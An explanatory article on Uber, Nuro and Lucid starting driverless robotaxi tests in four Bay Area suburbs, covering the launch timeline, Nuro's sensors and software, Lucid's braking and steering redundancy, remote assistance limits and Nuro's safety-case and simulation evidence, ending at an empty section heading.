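# Driverless Testing of the Uber, Nuro and Lucid Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area

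## What the three companies announced, and how the project began

The Uber, Nuro and Lucid robotaxi is a Lucid Gravity, an electric sport utility vehicle, with Nuro's self-driving system. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Passengers will book this one in Uber's ride-hailing app. Lucid is an American maker of luxury electric cars. Nuro, in Mountain View, California, develops driving software and started out with delivery robots. The three companies formed their partnership in July 2025 and later chose the San Francisco Bay Area for the first service.

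On November 24, 2026, Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced that their robotaxis had begun driving on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel. Until then, a trained employee had sat in the driver's seat on every trip. The public cannot ride yet. Employees will take the first driverless rides, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), and the companies now expect to open the service in the first quarter of 2027, though in January they were aiming for 2026.

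### The terms

Nuro's system, the Nuro Driver, is a "Level 4" system, and Lucid (2025) also describes it that way. The engineering body SAE International maintains this scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a human must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to set conditions.

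Those conditions are the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, hours and weather in which a company has designed its system to work or a regulator permits it to work. For example, under an older approval, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether a self-driving car may use the state's public roads, let Nuro test driverless vehicles in Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto. According to *Ready to Roll*, a post by NVIDIA, the chip maker whose computers Nuro uses, the approval covered any time of day, light rain, and light to moderate fog. Heavy rain and the nearby city of San Jose were outside the permitted domain.

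A safety driver, whom the companies prefer to call a "safety operator", is a trained employee who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take over from the software. Driverless means that no human in the car is able to drive it, though staff elsewhere may still provide guidance remotely. Nuro's Gravitys drove themselves for almost a year with safety drivers on board, so they were not driverless during that time.

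### What changed on November 24

The driverless tests take place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and the companies plan to add other Bay Area cities next year. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the cars in these tests have newer hardware and software than those in the previous phase.

The four cities are suburbs in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, about 30 to 40 miles south-east of San Francisco. Some reporters shorten "San Francisco Bay Area", the name of the whole region around the bay, to "San Francisco". The headline of Moon (2026), *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, ends with "in San Francisco", and Kothari writes of tests "in San Francisco and Houston". The difference matters because the city has denser traffic and steeper streets than the suburbs. Nuro's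 driverless permit also doesn't cover San Francisco, which is its own county. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported that the permit covers only Santa Clara and San Mateo counties.

Nuro also has its offices in these suburbs, in Mountain View. The older DMV approval listed three of the four cities, all but Sunnyvale.

It is unclear how many cars now run without a safety driver. Kothari writes that a fleet of more than 100 is in the driverless tests. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, writes that Lucid has delivered "more than 100" cars for the whole programme. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, notes that its main source gives no fleet size, trip count or distance for the new phase. "More than 100" is probably the size of Nuro's engineering fleet, its pool of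 test cars, some of which run without a safety driver. Kothari writes that the same fleet is also testing in Houston, so the cars can hardly all be in four Californian suburbs. Without a separate count of the driverless cars, or figures for their miles or trips, an outsider cannot tell whether the new phase began with a handful of cars or with dozens.

Employees will get rides before the public can book them. Samarth Kejriwal, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, referred to "our first driverless passenger rides in the coming months" in a statement quoted by Faisal. Lucid also has to build the cars for the commercial service, which are separate from the test cars. AiSeek, a second-hand source, reports that Lucid expects to start production within weeks. This fits a regulatory filing from earlier in the year that put the start in late 2026. The paid Bay Area launch would follow in the first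 quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that Houston would be the second market later that year.

EVMagz reported that the approvals Nuro had received by the spring did not allow it to charge for rides or to carry passengers without a safety driver.

### Who does what

Lucid builds the car. Nuro supplies the Nuro Driver, which consists of the sensors, the computer and the software that controls how the car moves. Uber designs what the passenger sees and touches, runs the app, and will own and operate the commercial fleet.

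Nuro does much of the present work on what headlines call "Uber's robotaxis." It leads the road tests and obtained the permits for them. In its guide to the car for police and fire crews, Nuro also says it owns the test Gravitys, which carry all three companies' logos. AiSeek reports that when the service opens, Nuro expects Uber to monitor the cars and provide remote assistance, in which staff outside the car answer queries from its software or suggest a path. The tests that began in November therefore try out Nuro's software and Lucid's vehicle on the road, but they cover only part of the service that Uber plans to run.

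### Nuro and Uber before the partnership

Nuro began as a delivery company. Its R3 is a small delivery vehicle with no seats, and Nuro had a DMV permit to make driverless deliveries with it before it had a permit for the Gravity, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. Such a company has to design a vehicle, get it built, and find delivery customers, as well as make the software work.

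In 2024 Nuro changed course and offered to license its driving system to carmakers and mobility companies for use in their own vehicles. In its post, NVIDIA describes the offer as a way for those companies to bring self-driving cars to market sooner. The Gravity project follows this model closely. Lucid makes the car, Uber runs the rides, and Nuro supplies the driving system.

Before the partnership, Nuro already had permission to run vehicles with no human aboard in much of the present test area, and it was testing and making deliveries in Houston, now the planned second market. That experience is much more relevant to driving than to carrying passengers, because a vehicle carrying only groceries has no one inside to injure or frighten and does not have to find a safe place for a person to get out.

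Uber had problems with self-driving cars long before this project. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, reports that in December 2016 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the necessary DMV permits. The DMV ordered Uber to remove them about a week later.

Uber continued to run self-driving Volvos in Tempe, Arizona. One of them flipped over after a collision in March 2017. A year later another struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone and later faced a lengthy criminal case. In the same years Uber was fighting a trade-secrets lawsuit from Waymo, Google's self-driving business, over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had moved from Google to Uber. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit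 to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and stopped building its own system.

The project returns Uber to robotaxi testing with a different approach. In 2016 Uber developed the technology and ran the tests itself. Now it buys the car from Lucid and relies on Nuro for the driving, and AiSeek reports that Uber has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi developers. This time the permits also came before the cars went on the road, and Nuro applied for them.

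### From partnership to empty driver's seat

Lucid joined Uber and Nuro in July 2025. The choice of the Bay Area became public on October 29, when Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported that Uber was preparing to offer rides there. The first test cars had arrived in September, and Uber said the number would grow to more than a hundred within months. At that point, people were still driving the cars manually.

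Autonomous road testing began in December 2025, with safety drivers behind the wheel. Chowdhry (2026), in *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*, wrote on January 6 that testing had started the month before and attributed this to the companies; Faisal also gives December. Kothari and an April report by Electrek (2026) date the tests to January 2026, probably because the companies announced them that month at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. There they also showed the production-intent car, which is the design they mean to manufacture, and the cabin that Uber had designed for it.

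In April 2026, Uber employees began ordering rides in the Gravity through the Uber app, always with a safety driver. The rides were meant to test how the software, vehicle and passenger experience worked together, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. The Next Web reported an engineering fleet of 100 cars, while Electrek (2026) reported in May that Lucid had delivered 75, so any single count may be unreliable.

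Nuro received two permits in the spring. The DMV first allowed it to test the Gravity on public roads without a safety driver. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* dates that permit to April, while Faisal dates it to May. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether a company may carry passengers in such cars, then allowed Nuro to carry passengers with a safety driver present.

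The companies announced driverless tests about half a year after the DMV gave permission. At the time of the permit, a company spokesperson said they expected to begin fully autonomous testing later in the year, Engadget reported. In the meantime, Nuro ran driverless trials on a closed course in Las Vegas.

### The launch date

The companies spent almost a year promising a launch in 2026, and the promise became a little more exact as the year went on.

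| When stated | Launch then expected | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | A major US city, later in 2026 | Faisal |
| October 2025 | Bay Area, 2026 | Bloomberg |
| January 2026 | Bay Area, later in 2026 | Chowdhry |
| May 2026 | Bay Area, late 2026 | Electrek |
| June 2026 | Bay Area, 2026 | Faisal |
| November 2026 | Bay Area, first quarter of 2027 | Kothari |

The delay could be anywhere from a few weeks to several months, depending on when in late 2026 the companies had planned to open and when in the new quarter they actually open. GeekRadar, Kothari, Maxwell and Faisal covered the November announcement, but none gives a reason for the delay.

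The November 24 announcement probably came too late for a 2026 launch, whatever else may have gone wrong. Only 37 days remained in the year. Before the launch, employees still had to try the driverless cars, Lucid had to deliver vehicles for the service, and Nuro and Uber needed any state permissions they still lacked for paid driverless rides. The earlier steps don't appear to have run late. Driverless tests began in 2026, as the spokesperson had said they would, and Lucid will meet the date in the filing if it starts building the commercial cars in December.

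The companies now have until March 31, 2027, about 18 weeks after the announcement, to complete the same list of tasks. Nuro did almost a year of supervised driving before its first driverless test on public roads, so the new schedule is not generous.

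## How Nuro's software and Lucid's controls drive the car

A right turn across a crosswalk uses nearly every part of the robotaxi. Lucid has released a picture of the cabin screen during such a turn, with a note that the car is waiting for pedestrians, and GeekRadar used the same turn to explain what the empty driver's seat changes. Suppose a Gravity is driving along a suburban road at 45 mph, which Electrek gives as the top speed under Nuro's driverless permit, and has to turn right into a side street about 260 feet ahead. A pedestrian 8 feet from the curb is walking toward the crosswalk over that side street at a normal pace of 4 feet per second, so she will step into the road in 2 seconds. If the side street is 36 feet wide, she will then be in the crosswalk for 9 seconds. The car will reach the corner while she is still crossing, so it has to stop for her.

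NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* follows the usual engineering division of self-driving into perception, sensor fusion (combining data from different sensors), localization (working out where the car is on a map), path planning and actuation (physically moving the steering, brakes and motors). In this car, Nuro handles everything through path planning, and Lucid handles actuation.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

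The Gravity has high-resolution cameras, solid-state lidar and radar, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Niro-Uber Robotaxi Moves to Employee Test Rides in SF*.

The cameras record color and fine detail, so they are the only sensors that can read a traffic light and the best ones for telling a pedestrian from a post of the same height. But a camera image doesn't contain distance, so software has to infer it from the apparent size of objects, how they shift as the car moves, or the overlap between two cameras' images. Camera systems also fail in conditions such as low light, rain, direct sun and a dirty lens, according to the technical blogger mummanajagadeesh in *Computer Vision vs. Sensor Fusion*.

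Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser light and, in the common design, timing the reflections. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points by day or night. Solid-state units do this without the spinning assembly on the roofs of many older test cars. A cluster of lidar points in the shape of a person, 8 feet back from the curb, is hard to confuse with a shadow or a picture on a bus shelter. However, lidar does not register the color of a traffic light, and droplets in fog or heavy rain scatter its beam.

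Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better than light does, and it also works in the dark. It measures distance, as well as speed from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the object reflecting it moves toward or away from the sensor. Its resolution is coarse, so a person standing beside a parked car can be hard to distinguish from the car. The Doppler measurement also misses sideways motion. Once the Gravity has begun to turn into the side street, the pedestrian is at her closest and is walking across its front. Her speed toward the car is then close to zero, so this is when radar helps least with her movement.

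None of the sensors can detect a person through a parked van, so if a van hides the curb, the software has to slow the car enough to stop for someone who might be there.

In *Interview by Dr. Juergen Dickmann, Senior Advisor DVN* (Dickmann, 2026), Nuro's Tilo Schwarz said the company chooses its sensors by first defining the operational design domain and its safety goals, then deriving the sensor requirements from them. Engineers then simulate which area each sensor covers, given the shape of the vehicle, and look for the smallest set that covers the scenarios. Driving at high speed requires long range, while detecting pedestrians and cyclists near the car requires good close-range coverage, often from more than one kind of sensor. The turn in this example requires both long range and close-range coverage within a few seconds.

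Nuro used to build its own lidar and radar because early suppliers had nothing good enough for a car. Schwarz told Dickmann that it has since switched to off-the-shelf sensors from large automotive suppliers. Nuro's undated product page still describes a "proprietary sensor suite", alongside solid-state lidar, automotive cameras and imaging radar, a newer kind of radar with finer resolution. Nuro may select and arrange the sensors itself while buying the parts from suppliers, or the page may be older than the interview. The page doesn't list the number of sensors or their ranges.

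Tesla is the best-known company trying to do without lidar and radar. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, engineers agreed for nearly two decades that a self-driving car needed several kinds of sensor, since each could make up for weaknesses in the others, until Tesla broke with that view in 2016. Elon Musk argues that lidar and radar are too expensive, harder to scale and unnecessary for safety, according to Contrary Research (2025). Schwarz told Dickmann that a vision-only system might beat the average human in many ways and still not be the best design for a car with no driver, because other sensors can add safety in bad weather and unusual situations. Nuro keeps cameras, lidar and radar by default unless it can prove that one contributes nothing to safety in a particular domain. Schwarz also called the hardware race "open", with lidar getting cheaper and radar getting sharper.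 In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, the safety expert Phil Koopman thinks the sensors are probably not the most important difference, because Tesla also has a large fleet gathering data, no fixed service area and end-to-end learning, while its rivals have small fleets and expand step by step. So a gap between Tesla's safety record and that of a lidar fleet wouldn't settle whether lidar is necessary. The case for keeping lidar looks stronger for the Gravity than for a private car, since nobody in the Gravity can take over when the sun blinds a camera, and a taxi can spread the cost of its sensors over many rides.

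### From sensor data to a planned stop

The sensor data go to a Drive AGX Thor, a computer that NVIDIA makes for automated vehicles. In a company release, RoboticsTomorrow's *Nuro Expands Autonomous Technology Leadership with a New Business Model* (2024), an NVIDIA executive said the Nuro Driver could put sensor processing, other safety-critical functions and the AI driving software on "a single, centralized computing system". According to the same release, the processor technology is Arm's Neoverse V3AE. Centralizing makes it easier to combine camera, lidar and radar data early, before separate programs have reduced each stream to a list of objects. It also makes the car rely heavily on one computer, so the design needs some backup for it.

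NVIDIA also supplies the lowest layers of software for the Uber car, including the device drivers. Schwarz told Dickmann that everything above those layers is Nuro's. Nuro would like its software to run on other companies' chips too, to reduce its risk and win more customers.

Nuro's descriptions of its driving software are short and don't quite match. On its product page, Nuro calls the software "an end-to-end AI model with reliable safeguards". End-to-end means that training covers the whole process from sensor data to driving path, without separately programmed stages. On its safety page, Nuro lists "a unified foundation model for perception", "AI-first behavior" and a modular control system. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then used for several tasks.

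In the interview with Dickmann, Schwarz described a hybrid of the two approaches. The system learns some behavior end to end, such as how to respond to a police officer waving traffic through, because nobody could write a rule for every gesture. But it also outputs objects, their classes and their tracks (records of where each object is and how it is moving) in a form that engineers can read.

In the example, the steps would go roughly like this:

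1. Perception produces an object of the class "pedestrian", with a track that puts her 8 feet from the curb and moving toward it at 4 feet per second.
2. Prediction estimates what she will do next. She will probably step into the crosswalk in 2 seconds, but she might stop at the curb to look at her phone, or start running.
3. Planning compares possible paths and speeds. Any path that takes the car through the crosswalk in the next 11 seconds conflicts with the likeliest prediction, so the planner chooses one that stops short of the crosswalk.

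The software repeats the whole cycle, including prediction and planning, many times per second. If someone stops and waves the car through, the next few predictions change, and the plan can change too.

The readable tracks are useful because they let engineers check what the car has detected, even when it behaves correctly. If a purely end-to-end model slowed down here, engineers couldn't easily tell from its output whether it had detected the pedestrian or was only slowing for the corner. With tracks, Nuro can measure how well the system detects a given object in rain at a given distance, and it can enforce safety constraints on the plan.

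Much of the industry is heading toward a similar design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a move toward end-to-end designs using transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model behind Waymo's driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving, and contrasts that design with pure end-to-end systems. Nuro also seems skeptical of pure end-to-end systems, having published an essay in April 2026 titled *The Architecture Debate: E2E Systems and the Myth of AV 2.0*.

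#### Checks on the model's output

Nuro mentions two protections against AI mistakes on its home page: "traditional system checks" and "a backup parallel autonomy stack" (a second set of driving software that runs alongside the main one). Schwarz also mentioned "safety monitors" that Nuro tests separately from the rest.

A traditional check could be as simple as comparing the planned path with the tracks and rejecting any plan that puts the car in the crosswalk while a pedestrian is there. This would catch a bad decision by the planner but not a failure of perception, because a pedestrian the system never detected has no track to compare with the path.

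The parallel stack could catch that error only if it detects people with a different model or different sensors, since two stacks with the same perception would have the same blind spots. Nuro doesn't explain on the page how independent the backup is, whether it runs on a separate computer, or which stack prevails when they disagree. An outsider would want to know this more than almost anything else about the software, because until November a safety driver provided a completely independent check on perception.

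#### Maps

A map would show the crosswalk before any sensor could detect it around the corner. Many self-driving cars rely on high-definition maps, which record lanes, curbs and signs in great detail and are expensive to make and update. Nuro says it combines sensor data with "low-cost map priors", using a foundation model for geographic data. These priors are starting assumptions that live data can correct. If the city moved the crosswalk last week, the system should detect the new markings and use those.

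Nuro makes a similar argument about driving habits. It told Reuters that its software learns the underlying structure of safe driving rather than memorizing rules for each city (Sriram, *Nvidia-Backed Nuro Begins Tokyo Test of Human-Like Zero-Shot Autonomy Vehicles*). That would make it easier to add cities, but Nuro still has limits on where it operates and still maps new areas.

### Lucid's steering and brakes

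Schwarz described a compact connection between Nuro's software and the car, in which the software sends commands for steering, braking and acceleration, and the car sends back signals about its status and safety. This lets Nuro keep most of its software unchanged when it moves to a different vehicle. Schwarz told Dickmann that Nuro got two new vehicle platforms driving themselves in the past year.

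Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) explains that partners brake the car by requesting a rate of deceleration, without having to work out brake pressures. Lucid's system provides that rate by combining regenerative and hydraulic braking. In regenerative braking, the electric motors run as generators, which slows the car and puts energy back into the battery. In hydraulic braking, fluid under pressure pushes the brake pads against the discs.

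The mix of regenerative and hydraulic braking has to change during a single stop. Regenerative braking saves energy, but a full battery can't take much more charge, and the motors provide little braking as the car nears a standstill. As the Gravity slows for the crosswalk, the hydraulic brakes will have to do more of the braking. If Nuro's software managed the changeover, it would have to track the battery's charge and the behavior of Lucid's brakes. Instead, it asks the car to slow by, say, 10 feet per second every second, and Lucid's system works out how to do it. Pressure and position sensors report how much braking force is available. Nuro's software needs this information to avoid planning a stop, say within 100 feet, that the brakes can't manage.

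Steering works similarly. Lucid lists duplicate sensors for steering angle and torque, the twisting force, and says the system constantly checks its own performance. If two angle sensors disagree halfway through a turn, the mismatch signals a fault before the car drifts toward the curb.

Lucid also says its brakes have a "fail-operational" pathway, meaning that they keep working after a part fails, perhaps with reduced performance. A fail-safe system instead shuts down into a safe state, as an elevator can by stopping between floors. A car can't shut down its steering or brakes this way in the middle of a turn. In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup and can push harder on the pedal when the power assistance fails. A driverless car needs a second way of stopping that works without a driver pressing the pedal.

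Backup brakes also need backup power. The Gravity has two low-voltage batteries for redundancy, according to Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for Texas police and fire crews. The plan takes this detail from Lucid's emergency guide to the Gravity itself, which lends some support to Lucid's claim that it designed in redundancy from the start. The rest of the claim is harder to assess because Lucid's account is a promotional article that gives no failure rates and doesn't describe the backup braking hardware.

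Lucid's cars will also run on other companies' driving software. The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to run at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe on NVIDIA's Alpamayo software, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). This gives Lucid a reason to keep its controls separate from any one company's driving system. NVIDIA, which supplies Nuro's computer, also competes with Nuro to supply driving software.

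### Stopping from 45 mph

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. The first is how far it travels before the brakes begin to act, and the second is how far it travels while braking. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the total is

*d = vt + v² / 2a*

At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet per second. Lucid's article doesn't give deceleration figures, so this estimate assumes that the brakes act half a second after the pedestrian comes into view and that the car brakes hard on a dry road at 0.7 *g*. One *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is 32.2 feet per second squared, so 0.7 *g* is about 22.5. The car travels 66 × 0.5 = 33 feet before it starts to slow, and then 66² / (2 × 22.5), or about 97 feet, under braking, for a total of about 130 feet.

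| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 mph, hard stop, dry road (0.7 *g*) | 33 ft | 97 ft | 130 ft |
| 45 mph, hard stop, wet road (0.4 *g*) | 33 ft | 169 ft | 202 ft |
| 45 mph, gentle stop (0.3 *g*) | 33 ft | 225 ft | 258 ft |
| 45 mph, hard stop, dry road, reaction time of 1.5 seconds | 99 ft | 97 ft | 196 ft |
| 10 mph, hard stop, dry road | 7 ft | 5 ft | 12 ft |

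In the example, the car is 260 feet away, so it can stop gently enough that a passenger would hardly notice. If a van hid the pedestrian until the car was 130 feet away, the car would have to make an emergency stop, and on a wet road it would still be moving when it reached the crosswalk. The sensors therefore need to pick out a person from well beyond 200 feet, and the software should slow the car early when something blocks the view.

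The 1.5 seconds in the fourth row is a plausible reaction time for an attentive human. If the computer reacts in half a second, the car stops 66 feet sooner, or about four car lengths. But this requires detecting the pedestrian as soon as she is visible, and the advantage disappears if the system needs an extra second to classify her.

The car has much more margin for error during the turn itself, because at 10 mph it can stop in about 12 feet, less than its own length. Most of the danger there comes from detecting a person late or predicting wrongly, and very little comes from the brakes.

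### When a part fails

Nuro tells first responders that its vehicles have enough redundancy to keep operating safely after a single fault. After a "significant" fault, the car turns on its hazard lights and comes to a safe stop, a state engineers call a minimal risk condition.

The car's response to a failure depends on which part fails. If one camera fails as the car approaches the corner, lidar, radar and any overlapping cameras can still cover most of that camera's view, and the car can probably continue, perhaps more slowly. If the main driving software fails, the parallel stack must at least stop the car. If part of the brakes fails, Lucid's fail-operational pathway must provide the stopping force. Nuro tests such cases by injecting faults in simulation and on a track, but its guide for first responders doesn't specify which faults count as significant, or whether the car will try to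 leave the traffic lane before it stops.

Redundancy lets the Gravity stop after a fault and gives it a choice of where to stop. If the fault comes halfway through the turn, stopping at once would leave the car across the crosswalk with its tail in a 45-mph lane. Continuing another 60 feet to the side of the street would be better, but the car can do that only if the steering, the brakes and enough of the sensors still work.

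If heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or ice sets in during a trip, the car will reach a minimal risk condition and wait, as it does after a fault. After a crash, it won't try to drive itself. When police signal with lights and sirens, the Gravity stops, disables its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights. It resumes driving only after an officer has told a Nuro specialist by phone that it may go.

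### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote assistance is for situations that the software can't resolve, like a lane closure that isn't on any map, and not for emergencies. Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that, under the industry's definition, the driving system alone determines how to act on the remote staff's advice safely. In a typical case that the robotaxi developer Motional described to the senator, the car stops and sends a remote worker a request for help and a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again before it moves.

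Nuro gave a similar account in its own letter, dated March 3, 2026. It wrote that its remote assistants "do not directly drive vehicles" and that the Nuro Driver can override any input from them that could create a risk. If the car loses its connection completely, it brings itself to a safe state.

The right turn shows why remote staff could not act as a substitute safety driver even if Nuro wanted them to. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collects the answers of seven companies. At 45 mph, the Gravity covers 13 feet in that time. If the return signal takes as long, the car travels 26 feet during the two delays. Adding 1.5 seconds for the person to react brings the total to 125 feet, nearly the distance the car would need to detect the pedestrian and stop by itself.

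#### Can Nuro's staff take the wheel remotely?

Nuro's documents are inconsistent on this. In the April 2026 guide for Texas first responders, a month after the letter, Nuro wrote that a specialist "may be able to maneuver the vehicle via teleoperation" if police ask for it during a stop. Teleoperation normally means driving a vehicle remotely. The guide also mentions a remote operator taking control after bad weather has stopped the car. Nuro says on its undated safety page that its teleoperations system "allows human operators to take control of vehicles if necessary".

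The statements may be compatible. In the letter, Nuro calls its software the only driver "when the vehicle is in driverless mode", and a car that has pulled over for police has left that mode. So remote staff might be able to move a stopped car slowly out of the way, but never drive one in traffic. Or some of the wording may be old, since one page of the Texas guide describes Nuro's operations "as of July 2024", before the Gravity project existed. It would help if Nuro stated clearly whether anyone can move a Gravity remotely, and at what speed. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

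#### Bad advice and lost connections

Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The case involved another company's software and doesn't show that the Nuro Driver would make the same mistake, but it illustrates the limits of overriding remote advice. Software can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect an obstacle on it. It has more trouble rejecting wrong information about the situation, because it requests help when it can't interpret the situation on its own.

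The senator's staff also argue that cars which stop when they lose contact must depend on remote staff to handle difficult situations. This seems only partly right. The Gravity doesn't need a connection to brake for the pedestrian, and Motional says its cars stop as a precaution when they lose contact. But the service as a whole depends on the network, and an outage could stop every car in the area at once.

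How often the cars need remote help would be a better measure of their dependence on it, but all seven companies, including Nuro, refused to disclose this. A car that needs advice once a month and one that needs it on every trip could both meet the definition of Level 4, but they would be very different to operate. The frequency will matter even more if Uber takes over remote assistance when the service opens, as Nuro expects.

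### What changed for the driverless phase

GeekRadar's account of the November announcement mentions no changes to the cars' sensors, computer or software. If Nuro changed any of these, outsiders would need to know what changed to judge how much of the almost one year of supervised driving applies to the cars now running without a safety driver.

Nuro's guide for Texas is more specific about the limits on driverless operation. A Gravity with a safety driver may use highways and go up to 70 mph, but one without a safety driver must stay on surface streets with a posted limit of 45 mph or less. The California permit has the same 45-mph ceiling, which in practice rules out the freeways that most people would take from Palo Alto to San Francisco. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs more than twice as much distance to brake hard from 70 mph as from 45, and its sensors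 would have to detect hazards farther away. The cars in Houston still have safety drivers, according to GeekRadar.

The commercial cars will also have their sensors installed differently. Nuro's engineers added the sensors to the first test Gravity after Lucid had built it, while later vehicles were to get theirs on Lucid's production line, EVMagz reported. Factory installation should be more consistent, but Nuro will have to confirm that every sensor's angle matches the software's settings. A camera that is off by one degree places a pedestrian 260 feet away about 4.5 feet to one side, which could be the difference between the sidewalk and the road. Nuro says its mapping software calibrates sensors in real time, so the system may be able to correct small errors like this while driving.

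## The evidence for taking out the safety driver

Nuro has decided that the Gravity no longer needs a safety driver on some streets. The United States has no federal performance standard for self-driving cars, so developers largely decide for themselves when a car is safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Nuro needed a DMV permit before it could remove the safety driver, but it gathered the evidence and chose when to do so.

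### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It splits one broad claim into narrower ones until a test result, an analysis or an audit can support each of them. Aurora, the truck developer, has published the upper levels of its framework, which starts with the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The narrower claims cover normal driving, faults, misuse and unavoidable events, continuous improvement, and the company's trustworthiness.

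For the Gravity, one branch might run like this:

1. The car is acceptably safe without a driver on surface streets with limits of up to 45 mph.
2. To be safe there, it has to stop for pedestrians in crosswalks.
3. It does stop for them in simulated crossings, in staged crossings on a track, and in recordings from real streets.
4. The simulated pedestrians walk, hesitate and run much as people in Palo Alto do.

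The line about simulated pedestrians is an assumption. If it is wrong, the simulated crossings lose most of their value, and a reader can see this without understanding the software. A safety case also needs evidence that the engineers ran their tests properly, such as an internal audit. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* calls this "process" evidence, to distinguish it from "product" evidence such as the test results. According to Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101*, a finished case should let a company decide whether to remove its vehicle operators and help it explain that decision to regulators and partners.

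Uber said in October 2025 that Nuro would lead work on "a comprehensive safety case across dozens of categories", as quoted in Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026*. Nuro's *Scaling Safety* (2025) describes how risk assessments and lessons from operations, contributed by teams across the company, shape the design and safety requirements of each new product. The risk process follows an order of the US Federal Aviation Administration. The article is mostly about how Nuro organizes its staff, and it doesn't set out the claims or evidence for any particular vehicle.

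According to Nuro's safety page, commercial, safety, legal and policy staff set goals for a driverless launch, and engineers turn the goals into requirements and metrics. They test individual modules, such as routing, then the behavior of the whole system in the operational design domain, and finally the vehicle on public roads. Nuro launches if the vehicle meets the goals. Nuro's *Foundational AI & tooling* adds that a driverless release must go through 40 validation categories. Any later change requires a risk assessment and more testing, and a Safety Committee reviews the results.

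Forty categories are little evidence of thoroughness without the pass marks. Letting commercial staff help set the goals also involves a trade-off. A car that stops whenever it is unsure would hit very few people but would be useless as a taxi, so someone has to choose how much hesitation to accept. Nuro doesn't give that threshold on either page.

Nuro's rivals have disclosed more. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) introduces a paper with the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before a major software update, a new area or a new vehicle. Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, published its safety case framework in August 2026. Zoox adds up the risks from hardware, software and operations and compares the total with US crash data adjusted for its own roads. Its target is to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. As Axios pointed out, publishing a framework doesn't prove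 that a car is safe, since the company chose the method and the assumptions. But it does give critics something specific to challenge. Outsiders assessing Nuro have to rely on what each kind of test could show in principle.

### Simulation

Nuro builds its simulations from road recordings and adds synthetic material. It fills the scenes with "smart agents", simulated road users that react to the car. Engineers can also inject faults and measure delays.

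Suppose a pedestrian is walking toward a crosswalk as the Gravity prepares to turn. Ten walking speeds, ten starting distances from the curb, ten positions for a parked van, three levels of rain and three of daylight make 9,000 versions of the scene. No track crew could stage them all, but computers can run them in parallel and repeat them after every software change. That makes simulation the best way to find out whether fixing one problem has caused another. It is also the only decent way to test collisions that nobody would risk staging.

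The tests cover only what is in the library of scenes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all the relevant aspects of a system's operational design domain. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a written description to fill a gap. Before engineers can write such a description, they have to notice the gap, for example that the library has no scene of a child chasing a dog out from between two vans.

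The simulated people also have to behave realistically. If Nuro trains its smart agents on the same data as the software that predicts what pedestrians will do, the simulated pedestrians will tend to do what that software predicts, and the car will perform better in simulation than on the street. Nuro could check for this by comparing simulated results with real ones. A job advertisement, Nuro's *Senior/Staff Software Engineer, Behavior Verification*, mentions safety metrics that run on simulations, road logs and closed-course data, so Nuro seems able to make this comparison. It hasn't published how closely the results agree.

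### Driverless runs in Las Vegas

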